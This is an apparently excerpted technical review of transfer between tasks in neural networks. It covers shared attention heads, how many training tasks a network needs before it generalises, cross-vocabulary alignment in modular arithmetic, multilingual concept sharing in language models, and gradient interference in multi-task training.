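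The model had not already learned these tasks, since its accuracy on reversed addition was close to zero before the extra training and the maze tokens were new to it. But the experiment doesn't show what the model had gained from pretraining. More pretraining brings more practice with long documents, copying and code, and a better-trained model may adapt more easily. When Cai and colleagues repeated their joint training with this model, related arithmetic tasks again helped it add longer numbers, but copying the first number again did not.

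### Do the shared heads cause the transfer?

Cai and colleagues measured how similarly a network treats its main and auxiliary tasks in two ways. The first compares attention. For each head h, they took the table of attention weights between positions i and j and added up the differences between the tasks. The second compares ablations. They replaced each of the 36 heads with its average output, recorded the loss of accuracy Δ on each task, and averaged the differences:

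$$D_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i,j}\left|A^{\text{main}}_{h,ij} - A^{\text{aux}}_{h,ij}\right| \qquad D_{\text{ablation}} = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{h}\left|\Delta^{\text{main}}_{h} - \Delta^{\text{aux}}_{h}\right|$$

They followed both measures through training, along with the gap in accuracy between the two tasks. For addition and subtraction, all three rose and fell together, so the tasks used their heads most similarly when transfer was strongest. For the string tasks, only the ablation measure followed the gap. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) likewise found that transfer in translation models matched the overlap in heads more closely when overlap was based on the heads' effect on accuracy than when it was based on their attention.

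These are correlations, and the second may be partly automatic. Ablation can't lower accuracy much on a task the network already gets wrong, so if the ablations used long inputs, the two tasks would look different whenever addition lagged behind. Neither measure tracked the gap when the network learned to copy the first number, but this is a weak check because addition never caught up in that case and the gap probably changed little. Circuit overlap is weak evidence anyway, since two tasks can use the same head for different purposes.

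Testing whether shared heads cause the transfer would require interfering with the sharing. Researchers could train a network on short additions and long subtractions but stop the subtraction examples from changing the heads that addition depends on. In a comparison network, they would protect the same number of other heads. If the shared heads cause the transfer, only the first network should fail at additions of 17 to 32 digits. Both should still add shorter numbers and subtract long ones; otherwise, the interference has damaged the network more generally. The test would need many seeds, because transfer varies widely between them even without interference.

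Performance on long additions rises and falls within a training run, so researchers could run a second test by copying the shared heads from a checkpoint where these additions succeed into one from the same run where they fail. Heads from a different run probably wouldn't work, because each network develops its own internal vectors.

Patching a trained network could also help, but the examples need careful matching. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) patched carries in a transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers. The answer digit changed as predicted in 85 to 95 per cent of cases when examples were matched one by one, but in only about 10 per cent when the patch used an average over unmatched examples. A failed patch between subtraction and addition would be hard to interpret, because carry and borrow can lie in different directions even within the same heads. *Necessary,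 Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found heads that were necessary for a task, and that often held readable information about it, but whose activations had no useful effect when patched into another prompt.

No known experiment blocks or transplants shared heads in this way. In the closest study, *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on short texts that described coloured shapes and assigned an item to each. Given a colour, the network had to name the item. It made no errors with up to eight shapes, as in training, but got only 37.2 per cent right with more. After training on pictures of the shapes, and then on a mixture of pictures and text, it got 69.5 per cent of the longer text problems right, even though the pictures never involved more than eight shapes either.

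Pictures take up more tokens than short descriptions, so the researchers tested whether longer inputs alone explained the gain. Adding meaningless tokens to the text raised accuracy only to 57.5 per cent. The researchers then patched activations between pairs of problems in which two strategies would give different answers. The network trained only on text mostly found a shape by its place in the list, while the network also trained on pictures mostly matched the colour. Matching works for a list of any length, but counting places tends to fail on lists longer than those seen in training.

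This goes further than the evidence on addition, because the patches identify which strategy each finished network uses. But Buzeta and colleagues did not test whether the gain would disappear if they prevented the change of strategy during the picture training.

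## How many training tasks it takes before a network learns a general rule

Asking a network to do a task that never appeared in training is a harder test than giving it longer inputs for a task it has trained on. Researchers train a network on some tasks from a related family and test it on the rest. A network that learns one procedure for the whole family should succeed on the unseen tasks, while one that learns each task as a separate skill should fail because training never gave it a circuit for them.

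The experiments rely on in-context learning, in which a trained network infers the task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. An operator token can't identify an unseen task, because the network would not have been trained on that token.

### Modular tasks with hidden coefficients

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, built a family of tasks from modular arithmetic. Every task has the form

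$$z = (ax + by) \bmod 29$$

with its own coefficients a and b, which makes 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. The network never sees the coefficients. It reads up to 32 triples of x, y and z, all from one task, and predicts each z from the triples before it.

Memorizing tasks in this family doesn't help a network with a new one, because any two tasks give the same answer on exactly 29 of the 841 possible inputs, which is no more than chance would produce.

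The researchers held back some tasks and some inputs from training. With few training tasks, the best six-layer networks could solve those tasks on new inputs but could not solve new tasks. With 256 or more training tasks, about 30 per cent of the task family, they began to solve unseen tasks. Their accuracy on the training tasks fell as this happened, which suggests that they had moved from recalling tasks to working them out.

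To get this result, He and colleagues chose the training tasks in groups of four that formed rectangles in the grid of (a, b) pairs, and put equal numbers of examples from each task in every batch. When they assembled batches at random, the networks learned no tasks.

### Finding the answer without finding the coefficients

Suppose that a = 3 and b = 5. The prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) with answer 13 and (3, 1) with answer 14, and the network has to find the answer for (4, 3). The two example inputs add up to (4, 3), so the network can add their answers to get 13 + 14 = 27. Calculating directly from a and b gives the same result, 3 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 27. Adding the examples doesn't require a or b, so the method works for all 841 tasks.

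For other inputs, the network must first multiply the examples. To answer (1, 0), it can take 23 times the first example and 12 times the second. The inputs then add up to (59, 58), which is (1, 0) modulo 29, and the answers add up to 467, which is 3. In general,

$$(x, y) = \sum_i c_i\,(x_i, y_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = \sum_i c_i\, z_i \pmod{29}$$

Two examples are enough to answer every question, provided neither is a multiple of the other. He et al. call this method Modular Regression. They also describe a simpler method, Ratio Matching, which multiplies a single example. From (1, 2) it can answer (2, 4), but not (4, 3). With Ratio Matching, one example covers only 29 of the 841 inputs, and 31 random examples would leave about a third of them uncovered.

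The networks' answers show which method they used. With only a few examples in the prompt, four-layer networks could answer only the questions that Ratio Matching covers. With about ten examples, they combined examples and solved unseen tasks almost perfectly. Two-layer networks, the smallest that could solve any unseen tasks, relied on Ratio Matching however many examples they had, and did worse. They also needed more than 256 training tasks.

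Both methods depend on multiplication, and the two-layer networks arranged numbers in a way that suits it. One first-layer head attended to the three tokens of a single example. When the researchers plotted its output along its two main directions, the input pairs formed a circle of smaller circles, ordered by their discrete logarithms. Zero, which has no logarithm, was at the centre. A second-layer head attended to earlier examples and formed circles that changed with the task. In networks trained on fewer tasks, these patterns broke down. This evidence is correlational. Ablating or patching the heads would be a more direct test.

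### Tasks made of reusable steps

A family can contain far more than 841 tasks without requiring more training tasks, if its tasks combine the same few steps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with parity tasks. Each task has a hidden set of positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if the bits at those positions add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise. For the string 10110 and the hidden positions 1, 3 and 4, the bits are 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, so the answer is 1.

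Networks that had to give the answer directly did only slightly better than chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many tasks they had trained on. This was true even with two hidden positions among ten bits, which allows only 45 tasks. When the examples also showed the running result after each hidden bit (1, 0, 1 in the case above), networks trained on enough tasks solved unseen ones almost perfectly.

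The written steps reduce what the network has to learn. If a task has T steps and each step has D options, there are Dᵀ possible combinations, but only D × T separate options. A learner that has met every option at every step can carry out any combination. In n random training tasks, a particular option fails to appear at a particular step with probability (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/D). The chance that any option is missing is therefore at most

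$$DT\,e^{-n/D}$$

and this falls to 1 per cent when n = D ln(100DT). The number of training tasks grows only a little faster than D, and hardly at all with T.

Trained transformers came close to this prediction. On strings of 15 bits, networks trained on 122 tasks were over 95 per cent accurate on unseen tasks, whether the tasks had three hidden positions or seven. Seven hidden positions allow 6,435 possible tasks, so in that case they had trained on fewer than 2 per cent of them. Using the last attention layer, a simple classifier could usually identify which hidden position the network was about to use.

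The choice of training tasks can matter more than their number. Using tasks with three hidden positions among ten bits, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out from training every task that used both bit 4 and bit 6. The network still got 96.2 per cent right on those tasks. They then left out every task in which bit 5 came second, though the network still saw bit 5 come first and third in other tasks. Accuracy on the left-out tasks was 45.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

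The network therefore seems to have learned "use bit 5 first" and "use bit 5 second" as separate skills, which it could combine freely with others. This fits Michaud's theory of discrete skills if the skills are smaller than whole tasks, but it conflicts with the stronger claim that each task has its own stimulus-response pattern. The modular tasks may have a similar explanation. With 256 training tasks, each value of a and each value of b appears in about nine tasks on average, so many of the unseen tasks may have paired coefficients that had already appeared separately in training.

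Abedsoltan and colleagues found that training on a small fraction of the tasks was also enough in two other families. Tasks in the first apply a sequence of additions and multiplications to a string of bits. A few hundred training tasks were enough even when the family had 2²⁵ members, about 33 million. Tasks in the second translate a word through a chain of languages, and a few hundred chains were enough for a family of about a million. For translation, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, faster than the theory predicts. They suggest that this happens because errors accumulate from one translation to the next.

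### Regression, where memorizing gives the lowest training error

In an earlier study, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers prompts of up to 16 input-output pairs that followed y = w · x plus random noise. Each task had its own hidden vector w of eight numbers. There are infinitely many such tasks, but each network trained on a fixed set of M tasks.

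The best strategy for the training tasks is to weigh the M memorized vectors by how well each one fits the examples, then average them:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{memorizing}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for new tasks is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that uses only the examples in the prompt:

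$$\hat{w}_{\text{general}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here X holds the example inputs, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the networks more examples of the same tasks. The extra examples moved a network towards memorizing if its number of tasks was below the threshold, and towards ridge regression if it was above, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training error. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for an eight-layer network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller four-layer network.

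Two results are evidence that the transformer was not simply answering new tasks from nearby memorized ones, which could work with so many training tasks because similar vectors give similar outputs. First, the transformer did better on new tasks than a version of the memorizing formula that blurred each memorized vector by the best possible amount. Second, the threshold only about doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, whereas the number of memorized vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that length.

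Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold for the smaller network. A network with more capacity can therefore need more tasks to learn the general rule, presumably because it can memorize more of them.

### Why a general rule can appear and then disappear

He and colleagues found that a six-layer network trained on 256 tasks first learned to solve unseen tasks and then, with further training, lost most of that ability, while a four-layer network kept it. In the regression study, networks trained on fewer tasks than the threshold also came close to ridge regression and then moved away from it. The training time at which they came closest grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Grokking happens in the opposite order, with networks memorizing answers before they learn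 the general rule.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind this reversal. Each task was a ten-state Markov chain, a random process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next. A two-layer transformer read a sequence from one chain and predicted the next state.

The general method estimates the next state from what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. If the current state is 4, and state 7 followed six of its ten earlier appearances, the estimated probability of 7 coming next is 60 per cent. The network does this with an induction head, a circuit of two attention heads. The first head marks each position with the state before it. The second finds the positions whose mark matches the current state and averages the states there.

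In the memorizing method, the network identifies the chain and then retrieves its probabilities. The second-layer head averages information about all neighbouring pairs into one vector, and the last MLP layer combines this vector with the current state to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues patched the vector from one chain into a sequence from another, the network's predictions followed the first chain.

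The network's method depended on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, it memorized them and never developed the induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000, it developed the induction head first and memorized the chains later. Above about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because memorization takes longer and longer to appear as the number of chains approaches it. A second estimate was about 5,000.

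The lower threshold depends on whether the network forms an induction head before it memorizes the chains. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Slowing the induction head's training roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity as input, which speeds up memorizing, raised the threshold tenfold. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed, and among 64 otherwise identical networks, some formed an induction head quickly while others had none after 50,000 steps.

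The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified network with only the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that recalls the chains lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. This may be why the six-layer modular network lost its general rule and the four-layer one did not.

A network that memorizes its training tasks can still use one circuit for all of them. Gibson and colleagues found a single circuit that recognizes all the training chains and recalls their probabilities. In the simplified network, the same circuit could also generalize when it trained on enough chains and its vector had room for all 100 transition probabilities. Success on unseen tasks is therefore much stronger evidence of shared computation than failure is of separate circuits, because the network can't have learned a separate circuit for a task it never saw.

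Theorists disagree about why the general rule comes first. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar pattern for documents that mix several topics. Above a threshold of diversity, the general solution appears first, and it lasts longer when there are more topics. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the general rule is a simplified form of the memorizing solution, and that a network passes through it on the way to memorizing. On that view, the two solutions need not compete, whereas Gibson and colleagues found distinct circuits that do. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that competing strategies can also help each other form.

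The thresholds in these experiments differ by a factor of more than 100:

| Study | Task family | Size of family | Training tasks at which unseen tasks work |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Linear functions modulo 29 | 841 | 256 (six layers) |
| Abedsoltan and colleagues | Parity of 7 bits out of 15, with written steps | 6,435 | About 122 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains with ten states | Infinite | About 94, but temporary below about 7,000 |
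| Raventós and colleagues | Regression in eight dimensions | Infinite | 16,384 to 32,768 (eight layers) |

The rows use different criteria, so the numbers do not rank difficulty. Raventós and colleagues counted only tasks beyond the point where more training would undo the general rule. By that standard, the figure for Markov chains would be about 7,000.

### Mixing different kinds of task

All of these experiments varied the number of tasks within one family. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, varied the number of families instead. When a transformer learns in-context tasks from scratch, its error usually stays almost level for thousands of steps and then drops suddenly. Kim and colleagues trained networks on one to six families at once and measured how long this plateau lasted:

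| Families trained together | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Linear regression | Quadratic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000,000 steps | Over 1,000,000 | 35,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 | 9,900 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 5,100 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 | 2,400 |

The total number of examples per step stayed the same, so each family in a mixture of six got only a sixth of them. The network therefore left its plateau on linear regression after seeing about 1/110 as many linear regression examples as when it trained on that family alone. The gain also appeared in Mamba and Hyena, which don't use a transformer's attention.

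During the plateau, the network identifies the family but not the particular task. If the coefficients in a linear regression family average −0.5, for example, it predicts as though every coefficient were −0.5. It still has to learn how to use the examples to tell one function from another. Every family requires this, which may be why mixing them helped so much here but slowed learning in the modular networks of Furuta and Xu. A pathway that several families use receives a training signal from all of them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical model in which a network first learns the structure its tasks share, then learns their differences much faster.

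Kim and colleagues tested for a common structure by saving a network as it left the plateau on one family and then training it on another. The second plateau was shorter. They suspected the network had learned an induction head, so they trained other networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves. That did little to shorten the later plateaus, so the families must share something else, which the researchers could not identify.

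Adding a task can also help the others without that task benefiting in return. When Kim and colleagues added a task based on strings from randomly generated automata (simple rule-following machines), the other task families left their plateaus sooner, but the automata task did not.

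## When shared machinery lets knowledge cross between two vocabularies

A network that learns the same task in two languages with no words in common could use one circuit for both and still be unable to apply what it learned in one language to the other. Riemenschneider and Frank built such a case from modular arithmetic, where they could work out in advance which numbers to expect the network to match.

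### One arithmetic in two languages

Their one-layer networks learned arithmetic modulo 113 in two invented languages. Each language had its own output weights and its own tokens for the numbers, the operations and the equals sign, so the two shared only the body of the network. Nothing in the training data linked the 7 of one language to the 7 of the other.

Each network trained on one of five sets of tasks: addition, two copies of addition with different operation tokens, subtraction, addition with subtraction, or addition with maximum (the larger of the two numbers). The researchers analysed 20 networks for each set, all with at least 98 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in both languages. Reaching 20 took 20 runs for addition, 51 for subtraction alone and 72 for addition with maximum. Most of the rejected addition-with-maximum networks narrowly missed the accuracy threshold.

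For each language, Riemenschneider and Frank averaged the network's final vector over all problems with the same answer, which gave one vector for each of the 113 answers. They then compared the languages by the cosine between their vectors for the same answer and by the overlap between their answer subspaces. A language's answer subspace is spanned by the eight directions along which its answer vectors vary most. Two languages can have the same subspace but different directions for each number, just as two clock faces can lie in the same plane with one rotated.

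In the networks trained on addition alone, the two languages used nearly the same subspace. Their overlap was 0.944, where 1 means identical subspaces and random ones score about 0.21. But the cosine between matching answers was 0.015, so the same number pointed in unrelated directions in the two languages. When the researchers ran a problem in one language and took the highest-scoring number token from the other, that token was correct 1.1 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

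Ablation confirmed that both languages depend on the shared subspace. Removing the eight directions found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points, while removing eight directions found in a separately trained network lowered it by 0.1 points. The network therefore writes its answers for both languages in the same few directions, but this result doesn't establish that the same neurons compute those answers, or even that the two languages use the same frequencies.

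### Why addition leaves the numbers ambiguous

Addition stays correct under many relabelings of the numbers. Take p = 5, and replace every number x by 2x + 1 where it is an operand and by 2x + 2 where it is an answer:

| Original number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label as an operand | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| New label as an answer | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The sum 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 3 + 2 = 0, which is true modulo 5, and the other 24 sums also remain true. A network could therefore store the second language's numbers under these new labels and add them with the same neurons it uses for the first. Addition would work perfectly in both languages, but most numbers in one would match a different number in the other.

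In general, a relabeling σ of the operands and τ of the answers preserves an operation f if

$$\tau(f(a,b)) = f(\sigma(a), \sigma(b)) \quad \text{for all } a, b$$

For addition, the relabelings that do this are

$$\sigma(x) = kx + \delta, \qquad \tau(x) = kx + 2\delta$$

where k is any number except 0 and δ is any number. They work because (ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ.

No other relabelings work. Setting b = 0 gives τ(a) = σ(a) + σ(0), and substituting this into the condition gives σ(a + b) + σ(0) = σ(a) + σ(b). The function g(x) = σ(x) − σ(0) therefore satisfies g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). Since every number is a sum of ones, g(x) must be x times g(1), which is the k in the formula. With p = 113, there are 112 choices of k and 113 of δ, which gives 12,656 relabelings, and for every answer, at least one of them changes it.

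A trained network may have more freedom than this. If it adds numbers as angles, it could rotate the second language's circle by a different amount at each frequency, which no relabeling of whole numbers can do. Riemenschneider and Frank therefore do not claim that the two languages in a trained network must differ by one of the 12,656.

### Operations that settle which number is which

In subtraction the offset δ cancels:

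$$(ka + \delta) - (kb + \delta) = k(a - b)$$

The answers can then change only by the factor k, and zero times k is still zero, so subtraction determines only the answer 0. When a network learns both addition and subtraction with one set of number tokens, δ has to be 0. That leaves 112 relabelings, which can still change every answer except 0.

Maximum removes all the ambiguity. Because the maximum of a and a is a, operands and answers must be relabeled in the same way. The relabeling must also keep the numbers in order, since otherwise the larger of two numbers could become the smaller. Only the identity, which leaves every number unchanged, keeps all 113 in order.

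The trained networks followed these predictions closely:

| Training tasks | Relabelings that preserve them | Answers they fix | Cosine for answer 0 | Average cosine for other answers | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | None | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.944 |
| Two copies of addition | 12,656 | None | −0.083 | 0.003 | 0.928 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | 0.907 | −0.016 | 0.889 |
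| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.792 | 0.032 | 0.855 |
| Addition and maximum | 1 | All | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.924 |

The second copy of addition controls for practice. It doubled the training examples and added a second task token but did not align the numbers. Subspace overlap was high in every row, so it can't explain why only some answers aligned.

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested a change to the network while keeping the task the same. They trained 20 more networks on addition, but made each language use the same vectors for its numbers as inputs and as outputs. The operands and answers then have to share one relabeling, so δ must equal 2δ. That makes δ 0 and fixes the answer 0. In 35 of 40 cases (two directions for each network), zero in one language usually came out as zero in the other, compared with one of 40 in the ordinary addition networks.

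Fixing a number in this sense makes a match possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Of the 20 subtraction networks, 11 matched zero in both directions and nine matched it in only one. In the direction that failed, the network nearly always gave the same wrong number. The maximum networks had well-aligned vectors, but reading an answer through the other language's output weights worked only 12.5 per cent of the time.

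The result for maximum also has a simpler possible explanation. A network might match numbers across the languages by how often each appears as an answer, rather than by their order. Among all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, the maximum is 112 for 225 pairs and 0 for only one. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. The results for zero don't have this problem, because all answers to modular addition and subtraction are equally common.

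### Knowledge that crosses to the other language

To see whether alignment affects behaviour, the researchers attached a small classifier to each network's final vector to tell whether the answer to a problem was 0. They trained each classifier on 136 examples in one language and tested it in the other. They did the same for the answer 1. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Tasks the network had learned | Accuracy in the other language, "is it 0?" | Accuracy in the other language, "is it 1?" |
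|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Two copies of addition | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Subtraction | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and maximum | 77.8% | 77.2% |

These figures come from training the classifier and the network together. The pattern was the same when the researchers froze the network and trained only the classifier, so the network already had the alignment the classifier needed.

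The addition networks are a clear case of shared machinery without transfer. They also show that an added task can help in a way unrelated to practice. In the ListOps experiments, adding the maximum task let smaller networks learn sums. The addition networks could add without it, but including it changed which facts about the answers could cross between languages.

However, recognising the answer 0 takes little knowledge, and the test comes close to measuring alignment again. Riemenschneider and Frank do not report the classifier's accuracy in the language it was trained on, so there is no ceiling to compare the 77 per cent with. A more demanding test would be to teach the networks a new operation in one language and test them on it in the other.

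### Concepts shared across human languages

Human languages describe a world with far more relations than arithmetic has. Ordinary text also links languages directly, through names, numerals and translated passages. Pretrained models represent many common concepts the same way across languages, and some of the evidence for this is causal.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It describes the computation in terms of features, which are activation patterns that researchers extract from a model and can often interpret. Features for "small" and "opposite" were active in all three languages and led to a feature for "large", while other features determined the output language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt,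 the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

These swaps require a concept that has the same direction in both languages, which the addition networks lacked. The evidence is still incomplete. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the original prompt, and only ten of the 27 features in the shared groups had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuits for all three languages. The shared features also had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in the other languages.

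*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tested the same property by averaging a concept's internal vectors across several languages and patching the result into Meta's Llama 2 7B while it translated words. The translations improved. If each language had its own unrelated direction for the concept, as in the addition networks, averaging should have blurred the concept.

This doesn't require a dominant language. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on up to five languages and scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all). Scores were highest in the middle layers, even in a model trained without English, but models with four layers did not show this rise. Despite their shared features, the models did worse on Arabic, partly because the tokenizer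 split Arabic words into fragments that the first layers had to reassemble.

The measured amount of sharing also depends on the training data and the length of the texts compared. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that English and Mandarin shared almost no more concepts than chance in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, but shared more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the measured overlap between translated texts rises with their length. Later sentences in translated texts overlapped more than earlier ones, while later sentences in unrelated texts overlapped less, so they think the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. Comparisons between models therefore need texts of equal length.

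Models tend to share grammatical machinery between languages that require the same operation. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in models from five families to find those that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "she speaks". Across 29 languages, the important heads were in more similar places when both languages change the verb to fit the subject than when only one does. The heads for English became more like those for languages with many verb endings in exactly the cases where English adds an -s. An earlier comparison of English and Chinese by Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found evidence that models use one circuit for both languages.

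Gidi and colleagues compared where the heads are and how they divide their attention among the pronoun, the verb and everything else. Neither comparison shows whether the heads represent "third person" with the same direction in each language, and the addition networks are a reason not to assume that they do. The researchers also used fixed conjugation prompts rather than ordinary sentences.

### Facts that stay in one language

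Specific facts cross much less readily than common concepts. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, describes models that can combine several facts to answer a question in English but fail on the same question in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all Persian text about certain entities from a model's continued training. Some facts learned in English were then available in Persian, but most were not. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), a study of synthetic languages, traces such failures to models forming separate representations of a fact in each language very early in training.

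The most direct comparison with the arithmetic networks comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained language models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own tokens. Into the training text they mixed 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictional company sells, and varied how often each fact appeared in each copy. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in copy A to the number of appearances in A and in B:

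$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

The ratio of β_B to β_A measures how much one appearance of a fact in the other copy, B, helps relative to one appearance in A. At 100 per cent, the two help equally.

The ratio, averaged over both directions, was −2.6 per cent in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5 per cent in one with 7 billion, which amounts to no transfer. As in the addition networks, the two vocabularies' embeddings had similar overall geometry. A single linear map could bring many matching tokens close together, but without it the average cosine between them was 0.012. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that a single rotation can align models trained separately on different languages.

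This seriously challenges the view that richer relations bring alignment. English contains far more relations than addition and maximum, and shuffling its words would ruin most of them. Rare words can't explain the failure, because the comparison covered only tokens expected to appear at least 1,000 times in each copy during training. But Riemenschneider and Frank say only that relations make alignment more likely, and these models apparently learned each copy of English without finding the match.

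Direct links between the vocabularies worked much better. When the two copies shared only the most frequent 2 per cent of their tokens, the ratio rose to 59.9 per cent. Mixing words from both copies in 60 per cent of the documents raised it to 71.8 per cent. The shared tokens also had to mean the same thing. When both copies used the same tokens for different word pieces, there was again no transfer.

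Real languages gained less, with a ratio of 0.9 per cent for English and Arabic in the smaller model. Replacing each Arabic word with an English translation, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised the ratio to 12.6 per cent, but a shuffled dictionary gave only 3.0 per cent. Mixing Arabic and English words within documents hardly helped.

Closer alignment doesn't necessarily improve how well a model predicts text. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, changing only the tokenizer within each language combination. Tokenizers that gave each language a fairer share of the vocabulary made the representations of translated sentences much more similar in the early and middle layers. The effect of a second language on prediction errors in the first stayed within half a percentage point of its average. But this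 measure covers all text, so better transfer of a few facts would barely change it. The same models showed more sharing between languages in the neurons that store facts.

Gaber and colleagues also gave each pair of corresponding tokens in the two copies of English the same initial embedding. The ratio reached 78.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when the embeddings had to stay identical throughout. They conclude that training pulls matched tokens apart. However, the average cosine was still 0.939 at the end, so training kept most of the alignment, which it had not produced without the matched start.

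## Why gradient descent merges some tasks and separates others

Gradient descent lowers the total error in small steps, usually with a penalty on large weights. Ordinary training doesn't directly specify whether tasks should share a circuit. Whether they do depends on how a step for one task affects the others, which solution the network learns fastest, and which solution needs the smallest weights. Researchers have worked out these effects in networks simple enough to describe with exact equations.

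### How a step on one task changes the error on another

A training step of size η on task A moves the weights by −η times the gradient of A's loss. If the step is small, the loss of task B changes by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients. If their dot product is positive, the step on A also lowers the loss on B. If it is zero, B is unaffected, and if it is negative, B gets worse.

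The dot product of two tasks' gradients is a sum over all the weights, and a weight contributes only if both losses depend on it. Two tasks with entirely separate circuits therefore have a dot product of zero. Tasks that share weights can also have a dot product of zero, because positive contributions from some weights can cancel negative contributions from others.

Joint training takes a step on both tasks at once, so the change in B's loss becomes

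$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_B\rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B\right)$$

A conflict between the gradients of tasks A and B makes B worse only if A's effect on B outweighs B's own progress. If the gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5, B still improves, but at half the speed it would alone. If A's gradient is three times as long as B's, with the same cosine, B gets worse.

These formulas describe one moment in training, not the final circuit. Each step changes later gradients, and gradients shrink as the network learns. Once the network has solved two tasks, their gradients are close to zero, so there is almost nothing to compare even if the tasks share every neuron.

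*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the similarity of two tasks' gradients and the benefit of training them jointly. It also argues that the similarity is meaningful only if the tasks share training examples, with a sharp change at about 30 per cent overlap. Without shared examples, the gradients may differ because the inputs differ. Xu's networks meet this condition because they answer every task for each pair of numbers. Their gradients agreed under strong weight decay but not under weaker decay.

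Gradients also often conflict within a single task. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found no sign that gradients from different examples of the same task agree better than gradients from different tasks. A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients is therefore weak evidence that the tasks are incompatible, unless researchers compare it with the cosines within each task.

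Joint training can also do harm when the gradients barely conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a network learned to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys, and the cosines between the tasks' gradients were near zero or slightly negative. Yet as the resistivity data grew from 5,000 to 52,388 examples, the share of variance in hardness that the network explained fell from 87 to 67 per cent. Small conflicts may have accumulated over many steps, or the imbalance in the data may have hurt the hardness predictions in a way that cosines don't measure.

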